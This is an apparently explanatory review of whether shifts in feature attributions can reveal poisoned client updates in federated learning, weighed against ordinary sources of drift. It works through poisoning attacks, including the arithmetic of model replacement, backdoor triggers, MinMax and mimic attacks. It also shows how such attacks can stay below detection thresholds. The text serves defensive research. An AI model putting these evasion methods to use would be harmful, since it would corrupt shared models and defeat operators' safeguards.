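# Using explanation signals to tell poisoning from ordinary training in federated learning

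## Federated training, poisoning and feature attributions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner, called a *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a *server*, which combines the copies into a shared *global model*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Uses of federated learning include Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025).

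Because the server has no access to the training data, a client can train on falsified data or submit a falsified model, and the server will average the resulting model with the others. This attack is called *poisoning*. Some defences identify which input features each submitted model relies on and treat an unusual pattern, or an unusual change, as a warning, but ordinary training changes these patterns too.

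### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in *rounds*. In the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients makes one or more passes through its own data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. It returns the adjusted parameters, and the server replaces the global model with a weighted average:

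w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total number of examples across participating clients.

For example, one parameter starts the round at 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return values of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55 after training. Weighting each value by the client's share of the examples gives a new global value of 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.52. The smallest client changed its own copy the most, by 0.20, but because its weight is 0.1, that change moved the average by 0.02. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model. One digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters.

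The shared starting point affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading models and got a poor result when the models had started from different random parameters. When the models had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone.

Clients' data usually differ. A phone, for example, holds the messages and photos of one person, who doesn't represent everybody. The papers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed); *heterogeneous* is the plainer word. The labels may differ, as when one hospital sees mostly one disease, or the features may differ, as when it uses another make of scanner. Experimenters usually have to create these differences artificially. Zhang and colleagues draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution,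 a standard way of generating random proportions, with a setting that controls how lopsided the mixes are. *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) calls an honest client with a skewed distribution a "poor client". *Skewed-data client* is a better name, since there may be nothing wrong with the data.

### Ways of poisoning a round

An attacker can corrupt the training examples and then train as instructed. The simplest version is *label flipping*, which changes the labels of the images but not the images themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe three rules for choosing the false label. It can be random, a fixed target class, or the result of an inverse rule that turns label l into L − l − 1, where L is the number of classes. With the ten digits, the inverse rule turns a 3 into a 6.

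The attacker can also edit the update directly, without changing the data. It might send random noise or reverse the sign of its change. With the sign reversed, the small client in the example above would return 0.30 instead of 0.70, and the global value would be 0.48. This does little damage, but plain averaging doesn't limit the size of what a client sends. To move the global value to 2.00, the same client multiplies the change it wants (1.50) by the inverse of its weight in the average (10), adds the starting value of 0.50, and returns 15.5. The sum is then 1.55 + 0.12 + 0.33 = 2.00. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues set out the algebra of this attack, known as model replacement. It relies on the honest clients' changes adding up to nearly zero, as they do late in training and in this example.

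Attacks that simply wreck the model are called *Byzantine*. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the *trigger*, to some training examples and gives them a label of its choosing. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so accuracy on ordinary test inputs doesn't reveal a successful backdoor. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign has a particular sticker on it. In a distributed version, several malicious clients each train on one fragment of the trigger, so no single client's data contains the whole trigger.

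### Attributing an output to features

An *attribution* is a score for how much one input feature contributed to a model's output. The best-known recipe borrows from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory on dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it with features as the players. For a model with M features, feature i receives

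φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known and the others take stand-in values, called the *baseline*. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i becomes known as well. The fraction weights this change so that every order of revealing the features counts equally.

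Suppose a bank's model gives each card payment a fraud score from two yes-or-no features.

| Payment | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| At home, by day | 10 |
| Abroad, by day | 30 |
| At home, by night | 15 |
| Abroad, by night | 45 |

We explain the score of 45 relative to a baseline, a daytime payment at home. With two features, both weights equal ½, so each Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when revealed first and when revealed second. "Abroad" adds 30 − 10 = 20 if revealed first and 45 − 15 = 30 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 25. "Night" adds 15 − 10 = 5 if revealed first and 45 − 30 = 15 if revealed second, which averages to 10. The two values sum to 35, the difference between the actual score of 45 and the baseline score of 10. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

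If the baseline is instead a daytime payment abroad, "abroad" gets 0 and "night" gets 15, although the model has not changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes from choices like this that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It also cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To compare clients, a server must therefore use the same method and baseline for all of them and explain every model on the same examples, called the *reference inputs*.

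The exact formula for Shapley values needs a value for every subset of features, which is impractical even for a small 28 × 28 image with 784 pixels. *SHAP*, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values by sampling subsets, by fitting a weighted regression, or by using shortcuts based on the structure of a particular kind of model.

Other attribution methods do not use the Shapley formula. A local linear explanation fits a linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input and uses the coefficients as scores; *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives LIME as the prominent example. Gradient heatmaps such as Grad-CAM use the gradient of a class score to mark the regions of an image that support that class. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the original. *Interplay between Federated Learning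 and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack-detection scheme in which each client trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) beside its neural network and uses it to find the features behind the wrong predictions.

Shapley's formula has a second use in federated learning. In *FedSV*, Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025) treat the clients as the players and the accuracy of the combined model as the payoff. If an untrained model scores 10%, client A alone reaches 70%, client B alone 80% and the pair 85%, then A's value is (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5 points and B's is (70 + 15) / 2 = 42.5. These values measure how much each client helped, not which inputs either model relies on, so a detector built on them is not explanation-based in the sense used here. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues also treat this kind of work as separate from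 their main subject.

### Why anyone tried explanations

Most older defences compare model parameters directly. Krum, an early example, keeps the single update closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the rest. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, who built the detector *SHERPA* (2024) on SHAP values, argue that such comparisons both miss poisoned updates and flag honest ones.

Honest clients' models can have very different parameters and still give the same predictions. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) both multiply the input by 6, yet the cosine similarity between the pairs is only 0.68, where 1 means identical directions. This is less of a problem within a federated round, because all the clients start from the same global model and are unlikely to reach a distant equivalent. Heterogeneous data is a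 more practical concern. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues point out that filters of this type can discard useful updates from clients with skewed data.

A poisoned model's parameters can also be close to an honest model's. In the digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues, the last layer connects 512 internal units to the ten digits. An attacker who swaps the parameters for 1 and 7 in that layer makes the model read 1s as 7s and 7s as 1s, but changes only 1,026 of its 1,663,370 parameters, about 0.06%. The MinMax attack, included in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, searches for the most damaging update whose distance from every honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest ones. A plain distance test has no good threshold against this attack, and the more the clients' data differ, the farther the malicious update can be from the honest ones.

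Testing each model's accuracy is no way out. A backdoored model passes, and an honest skewed-data client may well fail.

Shapley values depend on what the model computes, not on how its parameters are arranged, so the weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) receive identical attributions. They also provide more data per example than predictions do, which helps a server that holds only a few examples. One digit image produces ten class probabilities but 784 attributions for each of the ten classes. The operator can also show the attributions to a client it has excluded. In an illustration by Sandeepa and colleagues, a region that marks the image as a 3 has high attributions in an honest model but not in a poisoned one.

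### What a change in attributions leaves open

Suppose another client in the fraud example returns a model that scores a daytime payment abroad at 12 instead of the first model's 30, but agrees on the other three scores. The night-time payment abroad still scores 45, so checking that prediction would not reveal the difference. But in that prediction's attributions, "abroad" has fallen from 25 to 16 and "night" has risen from 10 to 19. Any of the following could have caused this shift.

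- The model is still learning, and a few more rounds would bring the score for daytime payments abroad up to where the other client has it.
- The client's data are different. Its customers travel for work, and for them a daytime payment abroad is nothing remarkable.
- The world has changed. Thieves have stopped using stolen cards abroad by day, so the correct answer is no longer what it was. This is *concept drift*, a real change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.
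- Something has broken, for instance software that drops the country code from daytime records.
- The client has poisoned its data by relabelling daytime frauds abroad as legitimate.

*Explanation drift* is a convenient name for the difference in attributions, whatever its cause. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) uses the term for a problem in ordinary federated training, where the reasons behind a prediction differ from one hospital or phone to the next.

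*Explainable Federated Learning* (Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, 2026) gives direct evidence that attributions can shift without an attack. Its first simulation trained a federated model on synthetic data in which salary began to affect the answer only at round 20. The attribution for salary then rose, with no attacker present. In a second simulation, the rule changed for only some of the clients. A client with the new rule showed a rising attribution for the feature concerned, while a client whose own data had not changed showed a sharp fall, even though both were explaining the same global model. An honest client's attributions can therefore shift because other clients' data changed.

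There is little evidence on heterogeneous data. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, from a search that ran to April 2023, and found only one that measured how federated training affects explanations. In that study, which predicted taxi journey times, the clients' local models ranked the input variables differently, even though the combined attributions agreed with those of a centrally trained model. McMahan and colleagues had already listed corrupted updates from clients among the practical problems of a deployed system.

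A detector that compares attributions can establish, at best, that a model is unusual, which doesn't show that the client is malicious. An honest client with skewed data also produces an unusual model. In the mimic attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, malicious clients copy one honest client's update to give it undue weight in the average, so each submission is an ordinary model. A client with a faulty labelling tool and a client that flips labels on purpose can train on the same wrong labels and send in the same model. The server may be right to leave both out of the round, but it cannot justify accusing either of them from the attributions alone.

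## How attributions change in ordinary training

To flag a client's model as unusual, a server needs a baseline for how much attributions change without an attack. Learning itself causes part of this change, and a small example shows exactly how. Measurements of the rest are patchy.

### A model that learns two features at different speeds

Suppose a model predicts a number y from two independent features, both with mean zero. The first has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.1. The true rule is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. The model has the same form, with weights w₁ and w₂ that start at zero. Training lowers half the average squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If vᵢ is the variance of feature i, its weight obeys

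dwᵢ/dt = vᵢ (βᵢ − wᵢ), so wᵢ(t) = βᵢ (1 − e^(−vᵢt))

Time t stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

In this model, with the average input as baseline, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢxᵢ. We measure the feature's importance by the root mean square of this value over the data, |wᵢ|√vᵢ. We set β₂ to about 3.16 times β₁ so that both features end up equally important, and choose units that make both final importances 1. The importance of feature i then grows as 1 − e^(−vᵢt).

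| Time | Importance of feature 1 | Importance of feature 2 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 49% |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The second feature's share nearly quadruples with no attack and no change in the data. Its smaller variance gives it a smaller gradient, so the model learns it later.

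The same effect can make two honest clients' attributions differ. In federated averaging, a client that makes one pass through its data takes steps in proportion to its number of examples. If one client trains for time 10 in the first round and another, with half the examples, trains for time 5, the second feature's share is 39% in the first client's model and 28% in the second client's.

Suppose one client flips the sign of a random 20% of its labels. The labels enter the gradient only through their average product with each feature, which falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its honest value. The weights therefore approach 0.6βᵢ instead of βᵢ, at the same speeds as before. Both importances are 0.6 of their honest values throughout training, so their shares are unchanged. A detector that divides each client's attributions by their total before comparing them will find no difference.

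Raw sizes alone are ambiguous too. The poisoned model's importances eventually add up to 1.2, the same total as an honest model's at time 3. In this example the server needs both the total and the features' shares of it. At the same total, the second feature's share is 50% in the poisoned model and 21% in the honest one.

The shares match exactly because training starts from zero. In a later round, the client starts from the current global model. If that model is fully trained, the poisoned client's importances fall from 1 towards 0.6, and the first feature's falls faster. After time 1, the first feature's importance is 0.75 and the second's is 0.96, so the second feature's share is 56%. With longer training, that share returns to 50%. The attack therefore changes the shares in this case, but the 6-point shift is much smaller than the 26-point shift that ordinary learning produced between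 times 1 and 10.

### Settling during training

Attributions in real networks, which are nonlinear, also seem to change most at the start of training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify film reviews by sentiment and to judge whether a sentence answers a question. After each of five epochs (passes through the training data), Dhayalkar computed word-level attributions on the same 500 validation examples and divided them by their total. Dhayalkar defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation with the previous epoch's attributions. Drift fell early in training. After epoch 3, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

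Dhayalkar also reports that attributions stabilised at epoch 3 in every run, but this follows almost automatically from the definition. Dhayalkar defines the point of stability as the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive drift values is no higher than the run's median drift. Five epochs give four drift values. If these fall steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, which belong to epochs 3 and 4, so the rule always picks epoch 3. The result is the same whether drift falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.5 to 0.01.

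In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker word that revealed the label to the start of about 80% of the training examples, but to none of the validation examples. The marker's share of the attribution, measured on 200 training examples that contained it, peaked near epoch 3. Peak validation accuracy was only about one to four points lower than in the runs without markers. Real datasets also contain features that accidentally reveal the label, so a model trained without poisoning can come to depend on an odd feature much as a backdoored model depends on its trigger.

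Models may pick up features in a fairly repeatable order. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) tracked attributions while training models to predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a protein fragment. For two such models, three runs with different random seeds gave similar explanations. For one of the two, attributions on the same part of the receptor clustered together early in training in all three runs.

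Both studies trained their models centrally. The closest evidence on federated training comes from *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (Shahid and Mehboob, 2026), which trained a deepfake detector across five simulated clients and compared the global model's Grad-CAM heatmaps with those of a centrally trained model. It took the most highlighted fifth of each image and measured overlap as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. Between rounds 5 and 10, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.51 when the clients' data were nearly alike, and from 0.45 to 0.53 when they were moderately skewed. The paper concludes that the overlap had levelled off by round 10, but two checkpoints are too few to show this, and the rise of 0.08 with moderately skewed data suggests that the overlap was still increasing.

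No one appears to have published how much each honest client's attributions change from one round to the next on real data with no attacker present, which is the baseline a round-by-round detector needs most. Shahid and Mehboob compared the global model with a fixed outside model at two or three checkpoints. Jagtani and colleagues tracked attributions over many rounds, but on synthetic data with changes they had planted. An operator who wants this baseline has to record it on a federation of clients known to be honest.

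### Random seeds

Two training runs on the same data can differ because they start from different random parameters or take the examples in a different order. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that these differences change attributions even where predictions stay the same. Input gradients differed between deep networks whose training differed only in the random seed or in a single training example.

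Models trained with different random seeds can have very different explanations. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts vision models into three groups by the pattern of their explanations, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. In one configuration, training with three seeds on the same data distribution produced one model of each kind.

Explaining the same model repeatedly underestimates this variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used data from four online courses to compare how much feature importances varied across five models trained with different seeds and across five runs of the explanation method with different seeds. They varied much more across the models. A server that uses the spread of repeated explanations of one model as its margin of error will therefore set the margin too narrow.

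Coarser summaries of attributions may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that individual attribution maps vary with the seed, but finds that correlations computed from scores for whole image regions were stable across seeds for two standard image networks.

Attributions probably vary less within a federated round than in these studies, because all clients start from the same global model and only the order of examples and similar choices remain random. The studies' findings apply fully when a server compares clients with a reference model it trained separately.

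### Honest clients with different data

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* reports the widest set of measurements. It presents xFedAlign, a system for making clients' explanations more alike. Its tests used eight clients and 15 rounds, with each dataset split once evenly and once with a strongly skewed mix of classes. The paper measures drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a client's normalised attributions for a class and a common reference, averaged over clients and classes. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical attributions to about 0.69 for attributions with no feature in common.

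In xFedAlign, each client trains its main model as usual and also fits a simpler surrogate to imitate it. The client computes attributions on the surrogate, divides them by their total and averages them for each class. It keeps the largest values (128 of 784 pixels for the digit images), adds noise and sends the result to the server. The server takes the median across clients for each pixel and sends the medians back as a shared profile. Each client then adjusts its surrogate so that its attributions move towards the profile.

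The table gives drift for xFedAlign and for a simpler arrangement in which each client explains its own model and nobody coordinates the explanations.

| Dataset | Uncoordinated, even split | Uncoordinated, skewed split | xFedAlign, even split | xFedAlign, skewed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
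| News topics | 0.302 | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.166 |
| Film reviews | 0.045 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Census income | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Credit applications | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Brain scans | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Card fraud | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The uncoordinated columns are the more useful baseline for a detector. Skewed data raised drift on six of the eight datasets, by a factor of five on the digits and nearly twenty on the census data. It lowered drift on news topics and card fraud. The level of drift also depends heavily on the task, so a threshold from one application won't carry over to another. Honest clients with evenly split news articles disagreed far more than honest clients with skewed census records.

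The xFedAlign columns are lower partly because the system adjusts the surrogate, not the main model, so low drift there doesn't show that the clients' models rely on the same features. The aligned attributions would also give a detector less information, because xFedAlign has already removed some of the differences between clients. The surrogate adds variation too. Fitting it for four passes instead of one raised drift on the digits from 0.084 to 0.116, while the accuracy of the main models hardly changed. xFedAlign measures drift against the shared profile, while the uncoordinated arrangement measures it against the clients' average, so comparing an even split with a skewed one within either system is safer than comparing the two systems.

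In both arrangements, each client explains its model on its own examples, so the figures mix differences between models with differences between data. Rumesh, Senevirathna and colleagues had the same problem in *Comprehensive Analysis over Centralized and Federated Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Networks*. They gave ten clients network traffic in which the share of attacks ranged from 20% to 90% in one dataset and from 20% to 70% in another, then ranked the features by SHAP value at each client. The rankings differed from those of a centrally trained model, and the top feature matched that model's less often in the dataset with more attack traffic.

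But each client used its own training data to fill in the "unknown" feature values, whereas the central model used data from all the clients. For the top features, the change in SHAP value varied linearly with the change in the feature's standard deviation. The two-feature model predicts this even when the weights don't change, because a feature's importance in that model is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Every client in the first dataset also caught about 99.4% of the attacks, which suggests that a single shared model was producing different rankings on different data. Using the same reference inputs for every client removes this source of variation.

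### Manipulated attributions against that background

The xFedAlign experiments also included malicious clients, which sent false attributions that gave too much weight to one chosen part of the image. These clients kept their training loss within a set tolerance, so the attack targets the explanations, unlike label flipping or a backdoor. The experiments tested this attack on the digit images and pooled the results for even and skewed data.

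| Malicious clients | Added drift, uncoordinated | Added drift, xFedAlign | Top 128 pixels replaced, uncoordinated | Top 128 pixels replaced, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.0041 | 0.0016 | 38% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.0075 | 0.0049 | 38% | 21% |
| 40% | 0.0115 | 0.0087 | 38% | 38% |

The median in xFedAlign limits the damage while few clients are malicious. By 40% the protection for the top pixels has gone.

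The small size of the added drift matters more for a detector. Skewed data alone raised the uncoordinated figure by 0.090, about eight times what a 40% attack added. With skewed data, the figure also had a standard deviation of 0.006 between repeated runs, which is more than a 20% attack added. A server that monitored only this average would have little chance of noticing the smaller attacks. But the average hides individual clients, and a malicious one might still stand out if the server examined each separately. The choice of measure also matters a great deal, because the pixel rankings changed far more sharply than the average drift did.

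### Federated and central models

To test whether federated training changes explanations, some researchers have compared the final global model with a model trained on the pooled data. *Explainable Federated Learning for Taxi Travel Time Prediction* (Fiosina, 2021), the taxi study in the review by Lopez-Ramos and colleagues, made this comparison with six attribution methods. Its combined attributions matched those of the pooled-data model even though the clients' own rankings differed, so ordinary attributions in a global model don't show that the clients agree.

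*FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) trained an image network to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves, with five clients and 30 rounds. On 380 test images, the rank correlation between the federated models' explanation maps and the central model's was 0.74 to 0.76 for Grad-CAM and 0.61 to 0.67 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Stronger skew reduced the agreement slightly. With plain averaging, going from moderate to strong skew lowered the Grad-CAM correlation from 0.751 to 0.739 and the SmoothGrad correlation from 0.659 to 0.622. Most of the gap between these values and perfect agreement must have another cause. The central model used a different optimiser and training schedule, and all the maps came from a single seed per configuration. Without a second central model, we can't tell whether 0.75 is low or normal for two separate training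 runs.

Interpreting a correlation between attribution maps also requires knowing how low it falls when a model is broken. Saini and Manikandan replaced the central model's final layer with random values and compared the maps from before and after on 40 images. The correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which was higher than the correlation between SmoothGrad maps from two properly trained models. Much of a SmoothGrad map reflects edges and texture in the image, so two clients can have similar SmoothGrad maps even if one of them has a ruined classifier.

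Shahid and Mehboob's deepfake experiment covered a wider range of outcomes. They measured the overlap with the central model's heatmaps and also faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. To measure faithfulness, they masked the most highlighted 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on, and averaged the drop in the model's confidence that the image was fake. In the table, a lower Dirichlet setting means the clients' data is more skewed.

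| Training | Accuracy | Average loss of confidence | Overlap with central heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, setting 1.0 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, setting 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| Federated, setting 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, setting 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.13 |

With mild skew, the federated heatmaps were more faithful than the central ones by this measure, though they pointed to partly different places. Under the strongest skew, the overlap was only 0.13, close to the 0.11 that two random selections of a fifth of the pixels would score. Another 20 rounds raised it only from 0.127 to 0.132. Nobody had attacked this model, but it had hardly learned the task. Five in six of the dataset's videos are fake, so always answering "fake" would score about 83% if the test images had the same proportions.

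Shahid and Mehboob treat explanations as safe at settings of 0.3 and above, and at one point say that all three milder settings scored above the central baseline. In their results, however, the 0.3 model scored 0.049, significantly below the baseline's 0.069. They also report a perfect rank correlation between skew and loss of faithfulness, with p < 0.001, but a test on only four settings cannot give a p-value that small. Four points would fall in perfect order by chance in one of 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04, or 0.08 for a two-sided test. The collapse under extreme skew is clear enough without the correlation, but the results don't establish where any threshold lies.

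### Privacy noise

Many federated systems add random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's record. The usual standard, *differential privacy*, limits the possible leakage with a privacy budget, ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

Privacy noise can rearrange feature importances with little effect on accuracy. Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, trained decision trees across 20 clients to predict household energy use. Adding the noise changed the order of the most important features. At the strictest privacy budget, ε = 0.01, it spread importance across many features and displaced the one that ranked first in every other version, but squared error was only 1.18% higher than without the noise. A detector based on feature rankings might therefore raise an alarm over a change that would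 barely show up in a check of prediction error.

Privacy noise doesn't necessarily make explanations less faithful. *Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested two kinds of neural network on two network-traffic datasets, with ε between 8 and 1. Faithfulness rose with the noise, contrary to what the researchers expected, although it rose less at the strictest privacy budget (ε = 1). Much of the gain wasn't specific to privacy noise, because models without it showed the same gain when the researchers held them down to the same accuracy. The models trained with noise were worse at detecting rare attacks. On one of these, "man in the middle", the F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

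Attributions can change and still be faithful, so a server can't use this result to predict how far a client's profile will move when the client turns on privacy protection. But the result suggests that any honest client whose model is less accurate, for whatever reason, may have an altered profile.

CERN's *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* found that differential-privacy noise harmed both accuracy and explanations most at hospitals with unusual data. The federation it studied combined standard brain-tumour scans with data from a real hospital. Under strong noise, Grad-CAM heatmaps often became unusable. Noise would therefore make clients with skewed data, which already look different from the others, stand out even more.

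In xFedAlign, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the attributions themselves lowered measured drift on the digits from 0.133 to 0.082. The paper attributes this to mild noise smoothing out peculiarities of individual clients before the server takes the median. However, the 128 retained attributions add up to at most 1, so they average less than 0.008, and the noise's standard deviation is more than six times that. Unless the software rescales the attributions first, the shared profile must consist largely of noise, and closeness to it would reveal little about whether the clients' models agree.

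### The training and aggregation rules

Changing the training rule doesn't always change the attributions much. Saini and Manikandan compared plain federated averaging with FedProx, a variant that penalises a client for moving its parameters far from the global model and so might keep explanations closer together. On the same images, they found only small differences, some in each direction. However, they used a very weak penalty because stronger ones lowered accuracy.

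Aggregation rules designed to resist attacks have a larger effect. The intrusion-detection study compared plain averaging with three such rules. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, the trimmed mean discards extreme values before averaging, and multi-Krum works like Krum but averages several updates instead of keeping one. Under plain averaging, a strong attack on the submitted models cut detection performance from 0.83 to 0.20 and the study's faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.21. The other three rules preserved both detection performance and faithfulness.

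With no attacker present, the median and Krum made explanations somewhat less faithful than plain averaging did. The trimmed mean gave the best compromise. Because the server sends the combined model back to every client, changing the aggregation rule also changes the model that honest clients start from in the next round. The old baseline for attributions will probably be out of date after the switch.

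## Choosing what to explain and on which inputs

How much attributions vary among honest clients depends partly on what the server measures. Before comparing clients, the server must choose whose model to explain, on which inputs, and by which method.

### Client models or the combined model

Sandeepa and colleagues explain every client's model separately, which requires the server to receive each model in readable form. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, instead runs KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression, only on the combined model. This takes little compute and requires no access to individual models, but averaging nearly erases the effect of any one client.

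In the fraud example, "abroad" had an attribution of 25 in the honest model and 16 in the altered model. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted clients submits the altered model. If averaging the parameters also averages the outputs, which is exactly true only for linear models, the attribution in the combined model falls from 25 to 24.91. Ordinary training could easily hide a change that small, and the server would not know which client had caused it. Explaining the combined model is more useful against an attack strong enough to dominate the average.

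### Secure aggregation

Some federations hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal information about the client's training data. *Secure aggregation* is a family of cryptographic protocols that show the server only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C want to change a parameter by 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B use 7, A and C use 3, and B and C use 5. A sends 0.20 + 7 + 3 = 10.20, B sends −0.10 − 7 + 5 = −2.10, and C sends 0.05 − 3 − 5 = −7.95. The messages add up to the correct total, 0.15, but none of them shows its sender's update. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a range wide enough to hide the update completely. A server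 that receives only such messages has no client model to explain.

Researchers dispute how much privacy this protects in practice. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) studied attacks in which a malicious server alters the global model to make clients' updates more revealing. They argue that these attacks are limited in practice and that clients can often detect them with basic monitoring. Their argument covers only one kind of leak, so it doesn't settle whether a hospital should send readable models to a server it doesn't fully trust.

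Trusted hardware offers a compromise. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which clients send encrypted models to an enclave, an area of memory that the server's operator cannot read. The enclave decrypts the models, filters out suspicious ones and releases only the average of the rest. An attribution check could run there too. But a malicious operator can reset an enclave to an earlier state and repeat the round without one client, and the difference between the two results exposes that client's update. DIST-FL guards against this by having several servers keep a shared record of each round.

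*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for its Gboard keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of model updates. Only published programs inside protected hardware can decrypt the examples, and the operator sees anonymised results. Phones don't compute updates, so an attacker can no longer edit one, but it can still upload falsified examples. An attribution check would have to be part of the published program, and naming a suspicious phone in a report could break the program's privacy guarantee.

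Another possibility is to compute attributions on encrypted updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites a scheme that computes similarity scores this way. Attributions would be much slower, because SHAP has to run or differentiate the model many times, whereas a similarity score takes one pass over the parameters.

### Finding single clients from group sums

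A server can also apply secure aggregation to small, overlapping groups and test each group's sum. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from medical group testing, where a laboratory pools blood samples to run fewer tests. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) extends it to many rounds.

One illustration in *Detect & Score* puts five clients into three groups, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If client 5 is the only attacker and the tests are error-free, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5} fail and {1, 3, 4} passes. Each client would produce a different pattern of passes and failures if it were the only attacker, so three tests are enough to identify a single attacker. They are not enough to identify two, because if clients 1 and 2 are both malicious, all three groups fail, as they would if client 4 were the only attacker.

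The overlap reduces privacy somewhat. If the server subtracts the sum for {1, 4, 5} from the sum for {1, 3, 4}, it gets client 3's model minus client 5's, which isolates a combination of two clients even though every group has three members. *FedGT* proves that, in general, clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients that any combination of the group sums can isolate.

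*FedGT* tests each group mainly by the accuracy of its combined model on a small validation set. The method works with any yes-or-no test, including one based on attribution, although neither paper tried this. Averaging models within a group would dilute the signal less than averaging across the full federation. For example, in a group of three, one altered fraud model lowers the attribution of "abroad" from 25 to 22.

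*Detect & Score* trained image classifiers with 15 clients for 20 rounds, and the attackers shifted every label by one class. The table gives F1 scores with five attackers. "Group decoding" is *FedGT* with evidence accumulated over rounds. "Group scoring" raises or lowers the scores of a group's members depending on how the group's model performs compared with other groups' models in the same and neighbouring rounds. The last column is for a check that doesn't preserve privacy, which uses cosine similarity to compare each client's update with the combined update.

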